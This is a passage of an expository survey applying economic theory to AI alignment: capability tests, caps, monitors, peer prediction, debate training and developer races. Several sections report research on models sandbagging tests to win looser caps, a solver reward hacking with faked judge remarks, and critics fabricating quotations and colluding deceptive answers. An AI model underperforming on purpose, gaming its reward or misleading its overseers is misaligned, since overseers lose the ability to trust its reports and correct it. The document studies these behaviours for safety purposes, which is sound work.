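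1. The AI reports what type of system it is. A "report" can be any behaviour that the developer takes into account before deployment, such as a test score or a track record.
2. The developer recommends a plan and attaches a reward to each action, or forbids it.
3. The AI learns more about its situation and acts.

The developer has to ensure that the AI both reports honestly and acts obediently, and checking each separately isn't enough. Suppose a strong system would follow the plan meant for it, and would gain nothing by claiming to be weak if it then had to follow the weak system's plan. It might still gain by claiming to be weak and then using the weak system's looser permissions to do something a weak system never could. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation.

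An AI can hide an ability, just as a strong chess player can lose on purpose, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. This gives the developer an advantage over an employer who relies on what applicants say. The revelation principle still holds under this limit, because a strong system can send any message that a weak one can. The argument about the assistants therefore still covers every lie the AI can tell.

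Rewards cannot enforce every plan. Suppose an AI purchasing agent for a café sees whether the week will be busy, while the owner sees only the order it places. She wants a big order for a busy week and a small one for a quiet week. To the agent, the big order is worth 1 more than the small one in a busy week and 3 more in a quiet week. She needs a penalty of at least 3 on big orders to prevent them in quiet weeks, but any penalty above 1 also prevents them in busy weeks, so no reward scheme based on orders alone can work. Bergemann and colleagues prove that such rewards can support a plan only if the AI could not raise its total payoff by shuffling the plan's actions among the situations, since shuffling leaves the total reward unchanged. They derive a similar condition for honest reports. If the owner could also observe how busy the café was, she could set a separate reward for each order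 in each kind of week and get exactly the orders she wanted.

### When a lower score earns more freedom

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Bergemann and colleagues study it in a simple model. The right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, such as the amount to spend on a task, and every value is equally likely. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action and θ. The AI sees θ but aims for θ + b, where b is its bias, and it cannot take an action above its ability c. The developer tests the AI and then caps its actions.

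If the human knew the AI's bias b, her best cap would be 1 − b, or c if that is lower. With a bias of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, the AI takes its preferred action when θ is below 0.4 and takes action 0.7 otherwise. No other fixed action would serve the human better when θ is between 0.4 and 1, because 0.7 is the average of the values in that range.

The bias may rise or fall with ability:

| Ability | Bias of 0.4c − 0.1 | Best cap | Bias of 0.5 − 0.4c | Best cap |
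|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the bias rises with ability, the more able system gains by pretending to be the weaker one, because it then gets a cap of 0.78 instead of 0.70. To keep it honest, the developer must give it at least as much freedom as the weaker system. If these two systems are the only possibilities and are equally likely, her best choice is to cap both at about 0.74, which makes the test useless. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability, testing does no better than the best single cap.

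If more capable systems are less biased, they already get a looser cap and gain nothing by hiding their ability. Less capable systems would benefit from the looser cap but can't pass the test for it. Testing therefore lets the developer do as well as if it knew every system's ability and bias. If systems of middling ability are the most biased, the developer gives a range of them the same cap and loosens it for systems that prove extremely capable.

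Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that tie a model's release to its measured capabilities and require more safeguards as those capabilities increase. Such a policy gives a system that seeks freedom a reason to score low, unless scoring high also brings it some benefit.

Sandbagging appears to do little harm in this model. In the rising-bias case, the abler system causes an average squared error of 0.054 with a cap of 0.70. If it sandbags to get a cap of 0.78, the error is 0.056, and with no cap it is 0.072. Sandbagging adds little error because squared error changes slowly near the best cap. If some action between 0.70 and 0.78 were disastrous, the same lie could do great harm.

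### Is it better to align a system or to understand it?

A developer can spend money on reducing a system's bias or on becoming more certain what the bias is. In another version of the model, every system can take any action, and a training method produces a range of possible biases. Bergemann and colleagues measure alignment by the average bias and "interpretability" by how narrow the range is. Provided no possible bias is too large, the developer should set a single cap:

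- cap = 1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias)

A squared average bias of 0.01 tightens the cap exactly as much as a variance of 0.01, so the two are substitutes in deciding how much control to apply. They are complements in value, since reducing either makes reducing the other more valuable. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its average. Removing this uncertainty reduces the error from 0.0154 to 0.0087 if the average is 0.1, but only from 0.0549 to 0.0540 if the average is 0.3. The gain is larger in the first case because the better-aligned system gets more freedom, which makes knowing its exact bias more useful.

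With an average bias of 0.4, removing the uncertainty slightly raises the error, from 0.0726 to 0.0747. This result depends on an unusual definition of interpretability, since it compares two training methods. A developer who could examine a particular system, find out whether its bias was 0.3 or 0.5, and set the cap to match would reduce the average error to 0.0687. Such knowledge can't hurt her in this model, as long as the system cannot influence what she finds.

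### Using a weak AI to control a strong one

Developers may also have a trusted, weaker AI oversee a stronger one. In the model, this monitor knows the strong system's bias, perhaps from reading its reasoning, but doesn't know θ. The monitor also has its own bias, w. The human can let the monitor either approve the strong system or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5, or she can let it set the strong system's permissions or rewards. A monitor that sets rewards can make the strong system choose exactly θ + w, which is the monitor's ideal action and leaves the human with an error of w².

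Giving the monitor more power always benefits the monitor, but it benefits the human only if the strong system is a bigger problem than the monitor. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the strong system has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and otherwise none. Under Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, simple approval is best for the human if that probability is below about 9%, permissions are best between 9% and 12%, and letting the monitor set rewards is best above 12%.

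They also prove that the human can get the ideal action, θ, every time, even though the monitor is biased and she knows only an upper limit on its bias. She gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias in the strong system. A biased monitor would have an incentive to pick the wrong schedule and steer the strong system towards the action the monitor prefers. To prevent this, each schedule also includes extreme actions that the strong system would choose only if the monitor had picked wrongly. The monitor would lose more from these actions than it would gain from a small shift in its favour, so it picks the right schedule.

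The proof is elegant, but the design is risky because its threat is to let a powerful system do something terrible. If the monitor's bias can be as large as 0.1, the upper extreme action has to be above 1.56, on a scale where the right action never exceeds 1. The design also requires a monitor that measures the strong system's bias perfectly. If the monitor reported honestly but its estimate of that bias was off by 0.05, it would cause an extreme action 5% of the time.

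### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a person whose values differ from an AI's should delegate every decision to it only if it is almost perfectly aligned, even if both are rational and easy to understand. This result does not extend to delegating only some decisions. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang work out how much to tell an AI that may want either to help or to do as much harm as possible.

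Suppose a hospital knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without an AI, the hospital treats nobody. It could give the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60% and ask how the attribute relates to need. At best, the 40% group is exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, for an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, a hostile AI reports that nobody in that group needs treatment and two thirds of the other group do. This lie is consistent with the known 40% rate, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats the 60% who don't need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

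The hospital can protect itself by revealing only an attribute that singles out a rare group, just under 20% of patients. A hostile AI can still get that group treated wrongly, but it can't claim that at least half of the remaining patients need treatment, because that would put the total needing treatment above 40%. The payoff is now about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst. Suppose the hospital weighs the best and worst payoffs by the probability that the AI is hostile. It should then reveal the attribute that splits patients 40% to 60% if that probability is below one third, the attribute that singles out the rare group if it is between one third and one half, and nothing if it is above one half.

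The hospital can do all this without rewards or punishments, so the result depends less on what motivates the AI. It does need reliable records and the ability to limit what the AI influences. The cut-offs also come from comparing extreme cases. The good case assumes that the attribute predicts need perfectly, which a real attribute rarely would.

### Competition between AIs

A person might also consult several AIs with different faults. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI advisers sponsored by drug companies. Each adviser aims to help the patient recover but also favours its sponsor's drug. Each drug has only one maker, so if every maker has an adviser, these preferences cancel out and the average of the advisers' aims equals the doctor's own, although no single adviser shares the doctor's aims.

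Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the AIs' aims is within ε of the user's, apart from a constant. The companies first commit to how their AIs will converse, and the user then decides how to question them. If one perfectly aligned AI could have told the user the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that AI.

To see why, suppose ε is zero and one company switches to a perfectly honest AI. The user would learn the best action and take it, whichever company had switched. In equilibrium no company gains from switching, so the companies' weighted average payoff would not rise either. That average matches the user's payoff, so the user must already be doing as well as with the honest AI.

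The biases can easily fail to cancel. If the best treatment is exercise, all the drug companies lose by recommending it, and their shared bias remains in the average. AIs trained on similar data by similar methods could share faults in the same way. The equilibrium also doesn't account for collusion, since it only requires that no company could gain by changing course alone.

Bergemann and colleagues use competition differently, by making each AI's reward depend on how far its action is from another's. Suppose two systems have biases of 0.2 and −0.2, and the human knows only that the biases are equal and opposite. She can design rewards that use the gap between their actions to reveal and correct the biases, so that the systems end up at, say, θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. She can make the remaining error as small as she likes. But she has to know exactly how the biases are related, and it is hard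 to see how she could know that when she can't observe them.

### Promises, time and motives

Most of these schemes work only if designers keep their promises. In the sandbagging example, the developer promises both systems a cap of 0.74. Once the more able system has told the truth, the developer knows its bias is 0.30 and would rather cut its cap to 0.70. A system that expects this will understate its ability. An AI company would struggle to make such a promise credible, because it can normally change a model's permissions or retrain it whenever it likes.

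The model of Bergemann and colleagues is also static. It has one round of reports and then one choice of action, though the action can be a long plan. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends it to a continuing relationship in which abilities and aims may change. The developer can then use future permissions as a reward for behaving well now. Tian finds that one-sided tests can add a "verification rent" to what the AI earns from its private information, and that a developer with better monitoring should not always disclose everything it finds. A weakness of rewarding good behavior with future freedom is that the influence-seeking systems Christiano described would also behave well to earn it.

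The payoffs are deliberately simple. Squared error lets economists solve the problem on paper, and a single number for bias lets them rank systems. A real AI system might handle money carefully but give careless medical advice, so no single cap would suit both.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for an AI, unlike wages, can cost nothing and have no upper limit. They prove that scoring each AI's report against the others' can enforce any feasible plan if rewards are unlimited and the AIs' beliefs about each other differ in known ways. But even a huge reward has no effect on a system that ignores it, and Anthropic's Fable 5 hardly reacted to its share of the payoff in Malenfant's scripted game. Caps and prohibitions are more reliable because they remove actions whether or not the system responds to rewards, provided it can't get around them.

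Even with caps, honest test results depend on the system wanting what the theory assumes it wants. The system does not need to understand the rules, though. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, the ones they keep may behave as if they had worked out what the tests reward, even if none of them has. The theory would then describe the behavior that training selects for.

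## Do schemes that reward honesty work on real models?

The café owner, deciding how much milk to order, asks her manager how likely Saturday is to be busy. She can get his real opinion by deducting the square of his error from his score. If he says 70%, he loses 0.3² = 0.09 points if Saturday is busy and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is quiet. If he believes 70% and says so, he loses 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 points on average. He would lose 0.25 on average by saying 90%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

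A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that people do best on average by stating what they believe. The owner's rule is the Brier score. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

### When someone can check the answer

Developers usually train a model on questions with known answers by giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing can then only raise its expected reward, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also asked a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence, and subtracted a Brier penalty from its reward. On questions with some of the evidence missing, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62% compared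 with 63% after ordinary training.

The size of the penalty matters, because a model can also be well calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. That earns exactly 0. If the model has a probability p of being right and the Brier penalty has a weight of k, an honest attempt earns on average:

- p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, this equals p², so a model always gains by trying. With k = 2, it is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 by trying.

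Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn to fail on purpose. With k = 2, a model of 3 billion parameters got 10% of the hardest questions right in one dataset, compared with 21% when they rewarded only correctness. On the easiest questions, where trying usually earned more reward, accuracy fell only from 63% to 53%. When they used the Brier score as the whole reward, accuracy dropped to almost zero, although the models were honest about their confidence. But on one set of mathematics problems, training with k = 2 barely changed the same model's accuracy, so training doesn't always lead to the strategy that theory predicts.

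### When nobody can check the answer

Now suppose the owner wants to know whether a new coffee is good and has no palate of her own. Alice and Bob each taste it. A third person, the scorer, predicts Bob's verdict before and after reading Alice's. This is *peer prediction*, and Alice's score is:

- ln(probability of Bob's answer after reading Alice's) − ln(probability before)

Bob says the coffee is good. If Alice's verdict raised the scorer's probability that he would say this from 0.5 to 0.8, she earns 0.47. If it lowered the probability to 0.3, she loses 0.51.

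Suppose everyone knows that Bob likes 80% of the coffees Alice likes and 30% of those she dislikes. If Alice likes a coffee, she scores 0.19 on average by saying so and −0.34 by claiming to dislike it. She therefore does best by telling the truth, as long as Bob does too and the scorer treats her answer as honest.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. They prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. The proof assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that Alice, Bob and the scorer agree on figures such as the 80% and the 30%. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, provided the groups of participants and scorers are large and come from the same population. Suppose there are four possible answers, beliefs differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and one member's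 answer changes the probability of another's by no more than that factor. Their formula then requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many scorers for 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1. Smaller groups might be enough, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the undamaged model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions on 85 subjects, and a 0.135-billion-parameter model scored their answers. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of its lost accuracy. Asking a model judge to rate each answer directly, the usual alternative, worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

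They also tested how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer, and it improved as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small scorer can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on Alice's, and a misleading answer reduces the accuracy of its prediction more.

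That may be right, but in these experiments better predictors often made worse scorers, which the theorem does not imply. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a scorer of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, it was 0.24. The method also worked much better in science and mathematics than in other subjects. In general knowledge, models tended to score higher in the areas where they were less accurate. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to find out whether a scorer works, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

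### Agreeing on something false

Peer prediction pays for information about what other people will say. If Alice and Bob both call good coffee bad and bad coffee good, and the scorer knows it, they earn as much as they would by being honest. If both say "good" every time, they earn nothing, but neither can gain by changing alone. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) presents a scheme in which answering without tasting always earns less than answering honestly. A group could still get stuck in a bad habit, since knowing that an equilibrium exists tells us little about how anyone reaches it. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) proves that participants who learn from experience end up honest under that scheme, but the proof covers only questions with two possible answers and certain learning algorithms.

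Qiu and colleagues roughly tested collusion by varying how many of the four participants were deceptive. A 7-billion-parameter scorer gave deceptive answers higher scores than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. A 0.36-billion-parameter scorer mostly still gave honest answers higher scores. The deceptive participants received the same instructions but did not plan their lies together, and a group that did might do better.

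Models can also agree on a falsehood without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

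When two models share a misconception, each one's answer helps a scorer predict the other's, so both earn good scores for a sincere mistake. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with model judges, which overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark shared mistakes as correct. Adding more models helps less than it seems to if they all learned the same error.

A subtler difficulty is that the theorem is about average scores, and a person who gets a bonus only for scoring above some threshold may not care about the average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires that honesty give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of beating any given score. It found that no existing scheme naturally achieves this without strong assumptions. This matters for language models because Qiu and colleagues trained on which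 answers scored highest and lowest, and ignored the size of the differences.

### Setting two models against each other

Suppose the manager says the café made €40,000 last year and a rival accountant says it didn't. The owner has no time to check a thousand receipts, but the accountant can point to one that the manager entered twice, and the owner can check that one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* between AI systems on this principle in 2018. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts, they proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long the computer would take.

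Debate is a *zero-sum* game, in which one side wins what the other loses, so the debaters can't both gain by colluding. The theory is weaker when a liar can build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. Later theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce that risk.

Tests of debate on models not trained for it have had mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used weaker models to judge stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with input from only the model that wrote the solution. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to repeat the critic's assessment without checking it. Further rounds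 of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to measuring the judge's accuracy at all. A judge who believed everything would look accurate, simply because current models usually tell the truth. Their benchmark compares how far the judge believes an agent arguing for the right answer with how far it believes the same agent arguing for a wrong one. A bigger difference gives the agent more reason to be honest. Converted into percentage points of belief, their results were:

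| What the judge does | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Ignores the agent | 62 |
| Reads one argument from the agent | 61 |
| Questions the agent | 14–18 |
| Hears a debate | 68–71 |

In an experiment with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, the judge did best after hearing a debate, but only modestly better than when it listened to no one. It did much worse than either when it questioned a single adviser, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead it. The researchers had told the dishonest models to lie.

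### What happens when models train on debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, which they did not train, voted eight times on whether each solution was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

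Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included fake remarks from the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through many further rounds of training. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the decline matters more, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

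Debate may have held up longer partly because the solver learned more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. However, when they weakened the judge, its verdicts were more reliable if debate had a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, than if it had only two.

The rewards influenced the models more than the instructions did. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned nothing when the judge accepted one, so it learned to attack nearly everything. In another run, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer models with incentives, although these models were rewarded for persuading the judge, and telling the truth was only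 one way to do that.

In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic made up quotations from the solver when it faced the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, spurious criticism did fool the judge, although the solver still became more accurate.

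Irving's theory depends on the truth having an advantage in a debate, and one further test suggests that this advantage can be slight. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to recognise correct solutions well when trained to do so. They then replayed solvers against earlier and later critics. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving and the two were not cycling through the same strategies, so training had more or less settled well short of perfect play.

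### Paying people to judge honestly

Many reward models learn from annotators who are paid to compare answers. These annotators may be careless, or they may want to influence the model. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model both problems together in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. They want a payment scheme under which honest reporting is close to an equilibrium and choosing without reading is not an equilibrium. They propose paying annotators according to how much they agree with each other, but had not yet proved that this scheme meets both conditions.

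Strategic annotators can exploit the way developers pool their opinions. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the usual method works much like a Borda count, in which an answer earns points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. Three annotators rank the answers B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer A pretend that B is worst, A wins by 7 points to 6.

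*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charging annotators so that each does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. A company could deduct the charges from annotators' pay, but few existing systems include them, and annotators might well refuse them.

Spot checks are a simpler way to reward honesty. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied settings such as students grading each other's work, where a teaching assistant can regrade a few assignments. One option is to reward each grader for matching the assistant on the checked assignments and give a fixed reward for the rest. They proved that this gives stronger guarantees of honesty than a large class of peer-prediction schemes, and needs fewer checks. But it requires an assistant who can recognise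 good work, and there may not be one for the hardest tasks that people want to give AI.

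## Is the race between AI developers a market failure?

Suppose an AI lab has finished training a model and could spend another month testing it. The delay would cost the lab 10 units of money because some customers would go to a rival. Testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does 10,000 units of damage, so it would prevent 100 in expected harm. The accident would also ruin the lab, which is worth 500, but removing a 1% chance of that loss is worth only 5 to the lab, so it skips the test.

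The other 95 is an externality, like the sleep that the café's neighbours lose. Economists' standard remedy is to charge the lab for the harm that falls on others. With a charge of 95, skipping the test costs the lab 100 and testing costs it 10, so it tests. A charge of 6 would also change this decision, but the full 95 gets other decisions right too, because the lab will then accept any delay that costs it less than 100 and refuse any that costs more. (The example leaves out what people lose by waiting longer for a useful model.)

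Published safety research is also a public good. Suppose a method for detecting deception in models would cost 10 to develop and would be worth 4 to each of five labs. Together they would gain 20, but no lab will spend 10 to gain 4, and each would rather wait for another to pay. A lab could keep the method secret and sell a safer product, but then its rivals' models would stay dangerous.

Competition that hurts the competitors is not always a market failure. As Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, companies in a price war would all prefer higher prices, but their customers gain. Drug companies profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. The explanation Askell, Brundage and Hadfield find most plausible is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost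 of unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI, where customers can rarely judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

### A race that endangers the racers

In the opening example, the lab neglects safety because most of the harm falls on outsiders. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that developers may neglect safety even when a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

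In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, teams don't care which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

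Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ n.

The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

- s = µ ÷ (e × n), or full safety if this is above 1

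If the importance of capability (µ) and the enmity between teams (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they choose full safety. A higher µ also reduces the danger, because a team gains less by cutting corners on safety when the outcome of the race depends mostly on capability.

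The surprising result concerns information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these probabilities:

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability expects to win half the time, and cutting safety would make each win more likely to end in disaster. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it loses little by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the stronger team always wins, but a close rival could overtake it by taking more risk. The leader therefore cuts safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the rival, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety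 level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time.

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because the most capable of many teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

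The race models assume a large advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues note that companies often do better by entering a market late, since they can copy the leader's research and learn how customers and regulators react. If that is true of AI, the pressure to cut corners is weaker than the models imply.

### When rivals restrain each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make agreements. Askell and colleagues asked when a company would choose to be careful in the hope that its rival would be too. Suppose two labs get 6 each if both are careful and 2 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. Write p for the probability a lab gives to its rival being careful. Being careful is rational if:

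- 6p + 0 × (1 − p) > 8p + 2 × (1 − p)

This is never true, so both labs are careless. But if fines or lost customers reduce the 8 to 5, a lab will be careful when p is above two thirds. If labs also come to fear mutual carelessness more, so that its payoff falls from 2 to 0.5, p only has to be above one third. Labs that fear a shared disaster more can therefore cooperate with less trust in each other.

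Later race models have explored how much danger it takes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each of about nine rounds. Unsafe development pays more at the time but adds to a company's risk of losing everything at the end. Two companies that always play safe get 59 each. Two that never do get 68 each before counting the risk. If only one plays safe, it gets 5.4 and the other gets 121.6, again before the risk. What happens depends on the probability that a company that always plays unsafe will lose everything:

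- below 51.5%, only mutual unsafe play is stable
- between 51.5% and 92.1%, both mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are stable
- above 92.1%, only mutual safe play is stable

Two unsafe companies do worse than two safe ones once the risk exceeds about 13%, so across a wide range of risk levels both would gain from an agreement that neither would keep. These figures cover only companies that never change strategy. In the experiment, falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Language models may not reliably predict how people would play, since leading models followed more extreme strategies than people did in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

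Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a model where two firms can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace, and if either firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Suppose their profits grow by 6% a year if both race and by 3% if both keep to the safe pace, and they discount future profits at 10% a year. In multiples of current annual profit, the two paths are worth:

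- pacing forever: 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ 14.3
- racing forever: 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06 + annual risk of disaster)

If the risk is above 3% a year, both firms would earn more by pacing than by racing, even if they care only about themselves. They may still race, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind and remains exposed to the risk its rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is intermediate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high.

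In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide new capabilities for a while is more tempted to break away, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. The 2013 result was the opposite because teams in that model could use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond to each other can also use information to check that a rival is holding back. This is a good argument for openness between developers that want to slow down together, but not for publishing capabilities when no developer intends to slow down.

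*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because the cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect either side's decision to race. Suppose a disaster would cost each side 1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening whoever builds the AI. Each side then has an expected loss of 100 whether or not it wins the race, so only the prize affects its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down reduces the risk for both firms. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain a developer only if it thinks slowing down would make a catastrophe less likely. That is plausible for a developer far ahead of the others, but less so for one of several that are nearly level.

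### Taxes, liability, insurance and licences

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profit, harm to others, and the contest for first place. A tax on expected harm addresses the harm to others but leaves the prize for winning in place. The tax also has to be about the right size. If the government in the opening example estimated the chance of an accident at 0.01% instead of 1%, it would charge only 0.95, and the lab would skip the test. Askell and colleagues thought people's ability to measure such risks was extremely limited, and warned that AI companies can usually move to another country.

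Liability doesn't require a forecast, because a court can assess the damage after an accident. If skipping the test created a 50% chance of doing 200 of damage to other people, the lab would expect to pay 100 and would choose to test. But liability adds no deterrent against the 1% chance of doing 10,000 of damage, because the lab is worth only 500 and would lose all of it even without a bill for the damage. Testing would pay only if the lab were worth more than 1,000. Courts may also struggle to assign blame for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information.

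Compulsory insurance can help when a lab's assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause. If the lab has to insure itself for the full 10,000, a fair premium is about 100 without the test and almost nothing with it, so the lab tests. The insurer must be able to estimate the risk, check that the lab did the test and pay 10,000. An insurer that would go bankrupt before paying in full has the same problem as the lab, since it can't lose more than it owns, and competition may push premiums down to reflect only that smaller loss. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy.

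With licensing, a government forbids a company to train or release a model until the company has met certain conditions. This works before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on the company's wealth, but someone still has to judge whether the model is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the US government the power to block dangerous models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputes over such judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law alongside regulation because he thinks neither is enough alone, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The opening example supports using both, because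 liability can handle the accidents a company could pay for but licensing is needed for the rest.

### Agreements between firms and between states

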